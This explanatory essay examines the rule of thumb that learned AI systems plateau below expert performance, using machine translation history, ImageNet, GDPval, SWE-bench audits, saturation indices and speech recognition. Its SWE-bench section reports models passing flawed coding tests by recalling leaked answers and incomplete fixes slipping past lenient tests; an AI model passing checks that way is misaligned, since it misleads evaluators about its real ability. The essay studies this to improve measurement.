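# Why learned systems often plateau short of human performance, and what the remaining gap means when lives depend on it

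## What the claim says and where it comes from

In artificial intelligence, a learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples or experience instead of instructions written by hand. People who build and study such systems often repeat a rule of thumb that the systems quickly reach a large share of a human expert's performance, commonly put at 60 to 80 percent, and then stop improving. The remaining gap hardly matters in a program that recommends films, but it may lead to a death in a car or a hospital ward, so the rule is worth checking before anyone relies on it.

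The rule packs together four statements, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. Learned systems improve fast in their early years on a task.
2. The early improvement takes them to a large share of expert performance, say 60 to 80 percent.
3. The number that shows this share measures something simpler than the expert's job.
4. Progress then stalls below the expert's level, and stays stalled although people keep working on it.

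Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A stalled project shows that progress can stall, but not that it stalls at 70 percent. A quick rise to three quarters of a doctor's score does not show that progress will stop there, because a system on its way to matching the doctor would rise the same way.

### A small example

In an invented example, a hospital wants a program that judges from a photograph whether a doctor should remove a mole. The engineers collect 10,000 photographs for which they know the right answer and use 9,000 of them as training data. The program guesses the answer for each photograph, and a procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers so that its next guesses are closer to the right answers. The engineers hold back the other 1,000 photographs as a test set, because a program can do well on its training data just by storing the answers. The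 program gets 720 of the test photographs right.

The metric is the single number engineers use to score the program. Here it is the percentage of right answers, so the mole program scores 72 percent and its error rate is 28 percent. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same test, so it depends heavily on who is in the group. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for engineers, Ng gives an example with medical images in which a junior doctor errs 10 percent of the time and an experienced doctor 5 percent, while the best reference for human performance is an error rate of 2 percent. Those error rates give baselines of 90, 95 and 98 percent, so the mole program reaches 80, 76 or 73 percent of human performance, depending on which is used.

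The metric also leaves out most of what a dermatologist does, such as asking how long the mole has been there, looking at the rest of the skin, and deciding what to tell the patient. A single score of 72 is not evidence of a plateau. The best score would have to stay near 72 for years, with the doctors still at 90 or above, while engineers kept adding photographs and computing power.

### An 80 percent that meant something else

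The 60 to 80 percent figure appears to be folklore. No known study or dataset shows that learned systems, when scored against experts, cluster in that range and stay there. The figure also has no identifiable originator.

An "80 percent" figure appears very early in research on machine translation, and a reader could easily mistake it for the source of the claim. Bull (1952), in *Problems of Vocabulary Frequency and Distribution*, warned translation researchers against what he called the 80 per cent fallacy. Word counts had shown that a few hundred words make up some 80 percent of running text, and people had concluded that a tiny vocabulary is enough to say almost anything. Bull's counterexample was James Joyce's *Ulysses*, where about 1,000 different words account for 80 percent of the novel's 260,430 words. Those 1,000 are only 3.3 percent of the 29,899 different words Joyce used, and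 the rare words carry most of the message.

Seven years later Bar-Hillel (1959), a logician who had started MIT's translation research, applied the phrase to work instead of words in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*. He considered a Russian sentence of twenty words, each with two possible English renderings on average, which makes 2²⁰, or about a million, candidate translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3⁴, or 81, candidates remain. He complained that many people see more than 99.99 percent of the possibilities eliminated and conclude that most of the work is done. Yet a fifth of the words are still unresolved, and he thought that no method of the time could leave fewer than five or six unresolved without spoiling the translation.

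He claimed that the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent could never be reached. He offered no measurement of effort to support this. Engineers still talk this way. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* reports that Sacha Arnoud, a director of engineering at the self-driving company Waymo, told a class at MIT that the first 90 percent of the technology had taken 10 percent of the time.

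These figures all count words on a page or hours of labour. None is a ratio of a system's score to a human's, so none can support a range of 60 to 80 percent of human performance. A set of machine-learning course notes, *Why human-level performance?*, describes progress as fast up to human level and slow only once the system has passed it, a rule of thumb that conflicts with the 60 to 80 percent rule for any one task.

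### Many problems, but the simple ones

The pattern is better sourced than the number. In 1952 machine translation occupied the equivalent of about three full-time researchers. By the end of 1958 it occupied between 200 and 250, at a cost of about three million dollars for the year. That autumn Bar-Hillel, one of the field's pioneers, toured the main American laboratories to see what they had achieved. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reports real progress but argues that people had drawn a false conclusion from it. Researchers had solved many problems rather easily, and an expert reader could often make good sense of the rough output, so many in the field felt that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel judged that the solved problems were "many but just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard.

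This includes the fast early rise, but its standard is lenient, since a text that an expert can make sense of is far from a good translation. It also gives no figure for the share of human performance reached. And the plateau was a forecast, because he was writing only seven years after his earlier survey of the field, when the research was too new for anyone to have observed a long plateau.

His warning about "95%" applies more directly to work where mistakes hurt people. The number was a slogan in the field, and he asked readers not to take it literally. Some groups had given up on matching human translators and proposed to settle for text that read smoothly and was probably right. Their programs could either print the most frequent English equivalent wherever a word's meaning was still ambiguous, or apply rules of grammar and meaning that hold only 95 percent of the time.

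Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous because a smooth sentence contains few cues that it is wrong, so a reader might act on a mistranslation. By 100 percent he meant only the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. He wanted to sacrifice smoothness instead. Where the program could not settle on a translation for a word, it would print several, or an ungrammatical muddle, and leave the choice to a human editor. Readers could then trust a smooth, unambiguous sentence about as much as a human translator's.

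Bar-Hillel (1960) believed that no program could supply ordinary knowledge. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey, he told a four-sentence story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader takes the pen for a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but the dictionaries and grammars of the time did not give a machine that fact. His colleagues answered that the machine could be given the knowledge. He dismissed this as a demand for a universal encyclopedia, and added that people know endlessly many facts by inference. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

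He conceded that sentences like this might be rare, perhaps absent from a whole article. He still concluded that, as long as some occur, a service that promises the quality of a qualified translator needs a human editor. This is the strongest step in his argument, and it does not depend on his claim that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out the right sense of "pen", which went far beyond his evidence.

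### Early success, then difficulty

Five years later, the philosopher Dreyfus (1965) treated translation as one instance of a general pattern. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his paper for the American research institute RAND, surveyed the whole field and described "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

Chess was among Dreyfus's best cases. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board. The next year another program played two passable amateur games on a full board, and Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted a computer world champion within ten years. Then in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played badly on a bigger board. Work on geometry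 followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. After his program had proved some elementary theorems, Herbert Gelernter forecast in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but none had done so by then. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's passage about the simplest problems in translation, and wrote that five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on the work over ten years.

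The other cases fit less well. Pattern recognition was the fourth area in Dreyfus's survey, after games, problem solving and translation, and he conceded that it had "no simple early successes" to fall away from. Logic fits even worse. The Logic Theorist, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of mathematical logic. That is 73 percent, inside the 60 to 80 band, so under the rule progress should have stalled. But Dreyfus himself reported, in a parenthesis, that a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Wang's method did not use the rules of thumb that the Logic Theorist relied on.

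Dreyfus thought a mistake of inference lay behind the disappointments. Two AI researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". He replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Much later he wrote of a "first step fallacy" and credited Bar-Hillel with pointing it out, although Bar-Hillel's 1960 appendix mentions only an "80% fallacy". The first step fallacy is to treat a limited early success as grounds for expecting final success by the same route. This assumes, without showing it, that the last step resembles the first and that no new kind of obstacle lies in between.

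Dreyfus also asked whether the field's difficulty was like approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon, where climbing harder brings the climber no nearer. He argued that it was like the tree. The distinction is useful because scores flatten in the same way in both cases, but continued effort makes sense only in the first.

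But an early stall predicts the final outcome no better than an early success does, and Dreyfus's critics had a point here. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry memo, the MIT AI researcher Papert (1968) objected that Dreyfus had not said how to measure the stagnation or how much progress would refute it. Papert also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Finally, he argued that Dreyfus had judged the field by its finished products, so when researchers turned from building whole systems to working on specific technical problems, an outsider would see a slowdown where an engineer would see a maturing field.

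Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program won easily. Dreyfus protested that when he said chess programs played below amateur level, he was describing the programs of the time, not predicting how later ones would play. That is a fair point, and one game of chess proves nothing about translation. But the nine-year standstill in chess, the clearest plateau in his paper, ended within about two years of the paper's appearance.

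### Programs written by hand

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs that people wrote out rule by rule, so it bears only indirectly on learned systems. The exceptions give the claim little support. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which included a learning routine, beat a former Connecticut champion, and Dreyfus counted it among the most impressive work in the field. Some programs could learn to recognise hand-printed letters, although in most of them a programmer still had to choose which features of a letter to use.

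The difference matters because the obstacle both men described was largely that nobody could write down everything a person knows about, say, boxes and pens. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) explained the later history of AI the same way. Programs built on facts and rules did impressively in simplified toy worlds but failed with children's stories, because nobody knew how to give them the common sense of a four-year-old. He treated neural networks separately. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its designer supplies no rules about the subject, only examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network produces those outputs from the inputs. If the trouble is that nobody can write the rules of common sense, a system that needs no written rules may escape it, though it may have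 other troubles.

Bar-Hillel partly anticipated this. In the survey, he doubted that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever produce high-quality translations consistently, and he expected the group at MIT to end up studying learning machines if it kept to its aim. He treated learning as necessary but did not say it would be enough, and he had little faith in statistics, though learned translation later began with statistical methods. Wilks (1993), in *Corpora and Machine Translation*, judged that IBM's system, built only on statistics from large collections of text, had done better after a few years than many sceptics had believed possible.

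So anyone who applies the rule to learned systems needs evidence from learned systems. Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, offers a modern version. Networks trained on large amounts of data had advanced rapidly in language and image generation, while Google's self-driving project, thirteen years old when the essay appeared, was still not in large-scale use. The essay attributes the difference mainly to how systems are tested. The usual tests measure average performance, and a car can have an excellent average but still be too dangerous for the road. This explanation doesn't require a plateau, since the average could rise every year and the car could still be unsafe.

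## How a share of human performance is measured, and which plateaus are real

A share of human performance is the system's score divided by the human baseline. It can look reassuring even when the system makes many times more mistakes than the people it is compared with.

Suppose a system answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a human expert answers 95 percent. The system's score is 84 percent of the expert's, but it makes four times as many errors, 20 per hundred questions compared with the expert's 5. If the system scores 99 percent and the expert 99.99, the system's score is 99 percent of the expert's, but it makes a hundred times as many errors, one per hundred questions compared with one per ten thousand.

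If s is the system's score and h is the human's, both as fractions of 1, then the share of human performance is s/h and the ratio of errors is (1 − s)/(1 − h). As human scores approach 1, s/h approaches s, while the ratio of errors grows without limit.

| System's score | Human's score | Share of human performance | Errors compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 95% | 60% | 8.6 times |
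| 76% | 95% | 80% | 4.8 times |
| 80% | 95% | 84% | 4 times |
| 80% | 99.99% | 80% | 2,000 times |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99% | 100 times |

A system at 60 to 80 percent of human performance makes five to nine times as many errors as an expert who scores 95 percent, but 2,000 to 4,000 times as many as an expert who scores 99.99 percent.

Guessing also distorts the share of human performance. The invented mole program from the first section scored 72 percent, which is 76 percent of the score of a doctor who gets 95. But each question has only two possible answers, so a coin toss would score about 50 percent. Subtracting those 50 points from both scores leaves the program with 22 points to the doctor's 45, or 49 percent. The program is therefore inside the 60 to 80 percent band by the first calculation and well below it by the second.

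### Two people and a thousand categories

A system's share of human performance depends as much on which human it is compared with as on the arithmetic. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. In its yearly contest, a program had five guesses to name the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reported the first human baseline, which came from two people. One practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more, and got 5.1 percent wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258, and got 12.0 percent wrong. The winning program of 2014 had an error rate of 6.7 percent, which was a little worse than the first person's and nearly twice as good as the second's. People mostly quoted the 5.1 percent figure. Early in 2015 a Microsoft team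 reached 4.94 percent and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title of its paper.

Shankar and colleagues (2020) measured the baseline again in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, using five trained people over about a year. Many of the photographs show several things, but the contest accepted only one label for each, so the five first marked every correct label for 40,000 images. They then took the test themselves, and only the newest programs of 2020 matched the best of the five. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4 percent more accurate than the best program. The gap was 10 percent on a new set of similar photographs, because the programs' scores fell there and the people's did not.

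This moves the date at which programs matched people from 2015 to 2020, or later for objects. Shankar and colleagues changed both the scoring and the people, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. Still, a "human level" based on one careful volunteer is weak evidence that a plateau exists or has ended.

### A share of wins

Experts can also compare a system with people by judging their work side by side. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study for OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their real work. The main results use 220 of these, which took a professional 404 minutes on average.

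Other professionals in the same occupation then received the request with two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work and ranked them. Each comparison took over an hour. The best system in the paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0 percent, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5 percent. These scores are a year old, and newer models have passed them. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

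The 47.6 percent figure is the share of comparisons in which the system's work beat or tied the expert's, so it doesn't mean the system reached nearly half of human performance. A system whose work is always slightly less polished than the expert's would score zero, while one that is slightly better on 80 percent of the tasks and ruinous on the rest would score 80. Parity is above 50 percent because ties count for the system. Two equally good professionals who tie a fifth of the time would each win or tie 60 percent of the time.

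So it matters how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how severe each of GPT-5's losses was. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23 percent of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work. In about 29 percent, the expert rated the work bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 percent of all ratings were catastrophic, which the paper defines as harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical injury.

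That 3 percent is a share of the losses. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so the rate over all its work was a little under 2 percent, or about one piece in 55. The paper doesn't rate the human work this way, so we don't know whether the professionals' rate was lower. The missing figure hardly matters for an office memo, but a hospital would want it for a diagnosis, and it can't be worked out from the win rate.

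The paper's estimate of time saved shows how the remaining failures reduce the benefit. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than the professional if only the time each spends on the task is compared. But an expert needs 109 minutes on average to review the result, and must redo the task if it falls short. Including both lowers the speed-up to 1.12 times, and with GPT-4o the expert would have been quicker working alone. The estimate also assumes that the reviewer notices every piece of inferior work, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

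The tasks were also easier to start than most work, because each came with a full written brief. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the briefs to 42 percent of their length so that the model had to work out the context.

### Steady progress that looks flat

Scores can level off for several reasons even while the systems are still improving. The simplest is that a percentage cannot go above 100.

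Suppose engineers halve a system's error rate every year, from 20 percent to 10, then 5, then 2.5. Its accuracy rises from 80 percent to 90, then 95, then 97.5, so the yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 5 to 2.5. On an ordinary plot of accuracy, progress seems to be stalling, even though the engineers eliminated half of the remaining errors each year.

Plotting the error rate on a logarithmic scale corrects for this. Equal distances on that scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 20 percent to 10 is as long as the step from 5 to 2.5, and steady halving appears as a straight line. The curve for a system that had really stalled, with error rates of 20, 18, 17.5 and 17.4 percent, would flatten on either plot.

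The choice of plot matters most where people are very reliable. Cutting the error rate from 20 percent to an expert's 0.01 percent takes 11 halvings. The first four bring accuracy to 98.75 percent, so the other seven all fall within the last 1.25 percentage points and look like a plateau on a plot of accuracy.

A straight line on the logarithmic plot shows only that the halvings are continuing, not that they take few resources or that each takes the same amount.

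### Wrong reference answers

The ceiling of a test is the highest score anyone can get on it, and it is often below 100 percent because some reference answers are wrong. This can create a false plateau even on the logarithmic plot. If 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong, and a right answer to those questions always counts as an error, a system with a true error rate of e scores 0.95 × (1 − e). As the true error rate halves from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5 percent, the measured rate falls from 24 to 14.5 to 9.75 to 7.4 percent. The measured rate can never fall below 5 percent, so the line flattens even if the true error rate keeps halving at the same pace.

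*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the life cycle of a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Models start below 50 percent on a new benchmark, improve, and level off at around 90 to 95 percent. Researchers then attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move on to a harder benchmark. Such a plateau gives little evidence of what models could reach, because the people who might have improved the score have stopped working on it.

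They cleaned a sample from each of 15 of these older benchmarks, covering arithmetic, logic, reading and similar skills, to make what they call "platinum" versions. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and discarded contradictory or ambiguous questions. One discarded problem has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second.

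The share of model errors caused by the bad questions varied widely between benchmarks. It was 77 percent on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and 48 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where good models scored about 95 percent. On the Winograd questions, which ask what a pronoun refers to, it was only 10 percent, so most of the errors there were real mistakes by the models.

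Some of the remaining errors are strange. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 pupils, one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated exactly 737, then rounded up to 738 with the explanation that the number of buses must be whole. It made this mistake in 20 percent of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first more than 85 percent of the time.

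All of these models date from January 2025 or before, so newer models may not make these particular mistakes. The best of them, OpenAI's o1, missed 2 of the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems. The method also slightly overstates the models' accuracy, because nobody inspected the questions that every model got "right". A bad question still counts as a success if all the models happened to agree with its bad answer.

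### The coding test that slowed down

The clearest recent example of a ceiling is in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a change that fixes the fault. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the human programmers' repair.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months before February 2026. The 100 percent ceiling doesn't explain the small gain, because the error rate also fell slowly. It dropped by about a quarter, from 25.1 to 19.1 percent, and at that rate would take about 15 months to halve. OpenAI engineers therefore examined the failures and published their findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

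They selected the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. In one case, a correct solution would fail unless it contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that only the original programmer had reason to choose. In other cases, the tests checked for fixes for faults that the description didn't mention.

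That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be near 84 percent, and a score of 80.9 would be close to that maximum.

But models can score above this ceiling, because a model that has seen the answer can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them used information from the project's later release notes, which named a setting that the tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks. Because flawed tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, the total no longer measured programming skill very well.

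Anthropic disputes that leaked answers explain its own later gains. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the benchmark, the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a program that estimates how likely each solution is to have come from memory. Anthropic then removed every suspect problem from the scores of all the models it compared. Its argument depends on the accuracy of the program's estimates.

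OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so the error rate halved about every four months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate audit that puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

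A score of 80.3 is possible even though 30 percent of the tasks are broken, partly because some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines the same weakness in the older benchmark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, hired four of the programmers who maintain the original projects to review the models' changes alongside human ones. It found that the projects would not accept many of the changes that pass the tests. Bad reference answers can therefore hide progress or create the appearance of it, and the only way to find out which is to read both the failures and the successes.

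### When a benchmark stops telling systems apart

Benchmark scores may also plateau because the benchmark can no longer separate the top systems. People in the field call this saturation, usually without defining it precisely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated.

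The rule of thumb predicts that systems will stagnate below the human baseline. Saturation is not evidence for that, and may even mean that the systems have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately leave human scores out of their definition of saturation, because good human scores rarely exist and because models can outscore people and still be easy to tell apart from one another.

To measure saturation they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and ask whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. For a test with n questions, they take the uncertainty of a score s to be

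SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

and combine the uncertainties of the two scores into one for the difference, SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² ). The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ.

If the top five are bunched together, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. The index falls toward 0 as they spread out. The paper counts 0.7 and above as high saturation, and 0.9 and above as very high.

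On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best scores 88, the uncertainty of the difference is 4.4 points, R is 0.45, and the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. If the scores were 30 and 28 percent, the index would rise to 0.91, which counts as very high, even though the models get most of the questions wrong. This happens because the formula doesn't measure how close the scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the second condition is automatically true. They acknowledge that a high index at a low score reflects stagnation.

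They applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025, and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. These 29 no longer distinguish the leading models, but because the index cannot separate the two conditions, scores on an unknown number of them may have stalled well short of the ceiling.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43 percent of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 55 percent of those older than five years, but that trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests had lower saturation indices, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

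The √n in the uncertainty is also a choice. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, which in the example of 90 and 88 percent would shrink the uncertainty from 4.4 points to 0.44 and the index from 0.82 to practically zero. The square root is meant to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating. With n instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent stayed in the same category. So the ranking is fairly trustworthy, but the finding that nearly half are saturated depends on a setting that reasonable people could choose differently.

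### Too little computation during the test

The last kind of false plateau appears when a test stops the system before it has finished. Papert complained that Dreyfus had judged all computers by the small machines of the first decade, and a similar complaint applies to tests of language models today. These models now solve hard problems by working through them at length, writing out steps, running programs and checking results. Engineers measure this work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most benchmarks limit how many a model may use.

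*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the effect of raising these limits. It ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added existing results from two tests of computer hacking. On the five benchmarks, models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record of its work grew too long, a summary replaced the older parts. A model could also submit an answer, receive either no feedback or only be told whether the answer was right, and try again.

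| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
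| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

On two of the five, a score at the usual limit would have understated the models' performance by about 12 points on average. The gains varied widely from model to model, and the figure for FrontierMath rests on only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. A fixed limit can therefore make progress between generations look slower than it is.

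McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the raised limit, and all six had gone flat on HealthBench within the usual limit. The flatness on HealthBench could mean that the models lacked medical knowledge that more thinking would not supply. It could also come from how the researchers ran the models, or from the automatic grader. The curves on SWE-Bench Pro may be flat partly because so many of its tasks are broken.

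A model's score can also depend on how the software around it is set up. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported on its *SWE-bench Verified* benchmark page that it had made a major upgrade to the tools and token limits it gives models. When Epoch reran key models, the same models scored significantly higher.

These raised scores need care where lives are at stake, because the curves give credit as soon as any of a model's answers is right, even if the model then changes its answer. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. A mathematician can check ten attempted proofs and keep the good one, but a patient usually can't do that with ten pieces of advice.

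### A test for a claimed plateau

Someone who meets the claim that a system has stalled below human level can put these questions to it:

1. Who are the humans? Find out how many there were, how skilled they were, and whether they had the same questions, time and scoring as the system.
2. Does the line still go flat when the plot shows errors on a logarithmic scale?
3. How many of the reference answers are wrong? Read a sample of the failures, and some of the successes.
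4. Are the leading systems bunched at the top of the scale, or bunched below the human score with room above them?
5. Does the score rise if the same system gets more computation, more attempts or better tools?
6. Were people still working on the task during the flat years, and how many years were there?

The slowdown on SWE-bench Verified cannot show that the models stalled below human performance, because OpenAI's audit gives no score for human engineers on the benchmark's 500 problems.

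## How often learned systems have plateaued below human level

The best-documented plateau of a learned system is in speech recognition. Unlike most of the programs Dreyfus discussed, the recognisers of the 2000s learned from recordings, so their history is a direct test of the rule of thumb.

### Telephone calls

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words the machine gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. Since the 1990s the field's main test has been Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls in which two strangers discuss a set topic.

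*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the error rates of leading systems as 43 percent in 1995, 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004. The evaluations used different recordings, so the comparisons are approximate. Still, the error rate more than halved in the first five years and fell by only a fifth in the next four, so progress slowed even when measured proportionally.

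Neatorama's *Rest in Peas* (2010) summarises an essay in which Robert Fortner argued that speech recognition accuracy had levelled off at 80 percent in 2001, compared with about 98 percent for people. In *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on Coding Horror, the programmer Jeff Atwood adds that more data and computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found the situation unchanged in 2006.

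The stall was real but less complete than that. The 80 percent figure fits the error rate of 2000, but by 2004 the best system was at about 85 percent. Atwood's own post contains a small counterexample. In 2004 Mike Bliss read a poem to his computer, and the software transcribed "it tries to understand" as "it tries to oven". When he repeated the experiment in 2008, after five minutes of voice training, it got all but two words right. This is only one man reading one poem, but it suggests that the technology was still improving.

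People had also put less work into the problem. Fortner himself wrote that "the funding plug was pulled" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead*). *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that test sets from 2002 to 2004 had gone unused for more than a decade. So part of the flat line may come from a lack of effort and measurement, though nobody can now say how much.

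A change of method ended the stall. In the 2000s, the component of a recogniser that judges which speech sound a slice of audio contains relied on statistical summaries of each sound's typical measurements. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, published a year after Fortner's obituary for speech recognition, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced that component with a neural network of many layers, and the error rate on one set of phone calls fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent in a single step. By 2015 several laboratories could easily get below 15 percent on Switchboard, and IBM had reached 8.0.

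### Who transcribes the calls

Microsoft claimed in 2016 that its system had matched people at recognizing conversational speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the 4 percent error rate usually quoted for people to a "personal communication" that nobody could check, so they measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription firm every week, and one week the researchers added the test calls to the batch without comment. One transcriber wrote each transcript and a second corrected it.

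IBM's researchers suspected the result was too high and ran their own measurement for the 2017 paper. They used three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, who listened to each recording three or four times and took 12 to 14 times its length to transcribe it. A fourth transcriber then checked everything. Both companies also tested on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually than strangers.

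| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 4.3% | 6.8% |

The systems had seemed to match humans on CallHome, but they made about 50 percent more errors than more careful transcribers. Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream". They also explained that Switchboard results overstated the systems' ability because 36 of the 40 people speaking in the test calls also appeared in the training data, and the systems were good at memorising how individuals talk. By contrast, only 15 of IBM's 1,975 hours of training audio came from calls like those in CallHome. In 2017 Microsoft accepted the stricter human error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and announced that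 its system had reached it.

Matching the best transcriber on CallHome took four years. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) combined four models to reach the transcriber's word error rate of 6.8 percent. They had tuned some of the system's settings on the test recordings, though, so the result slightly overstates the system's accuracy. On a different set of phone calls, the same combination got 9.0 percent of the words wrong.

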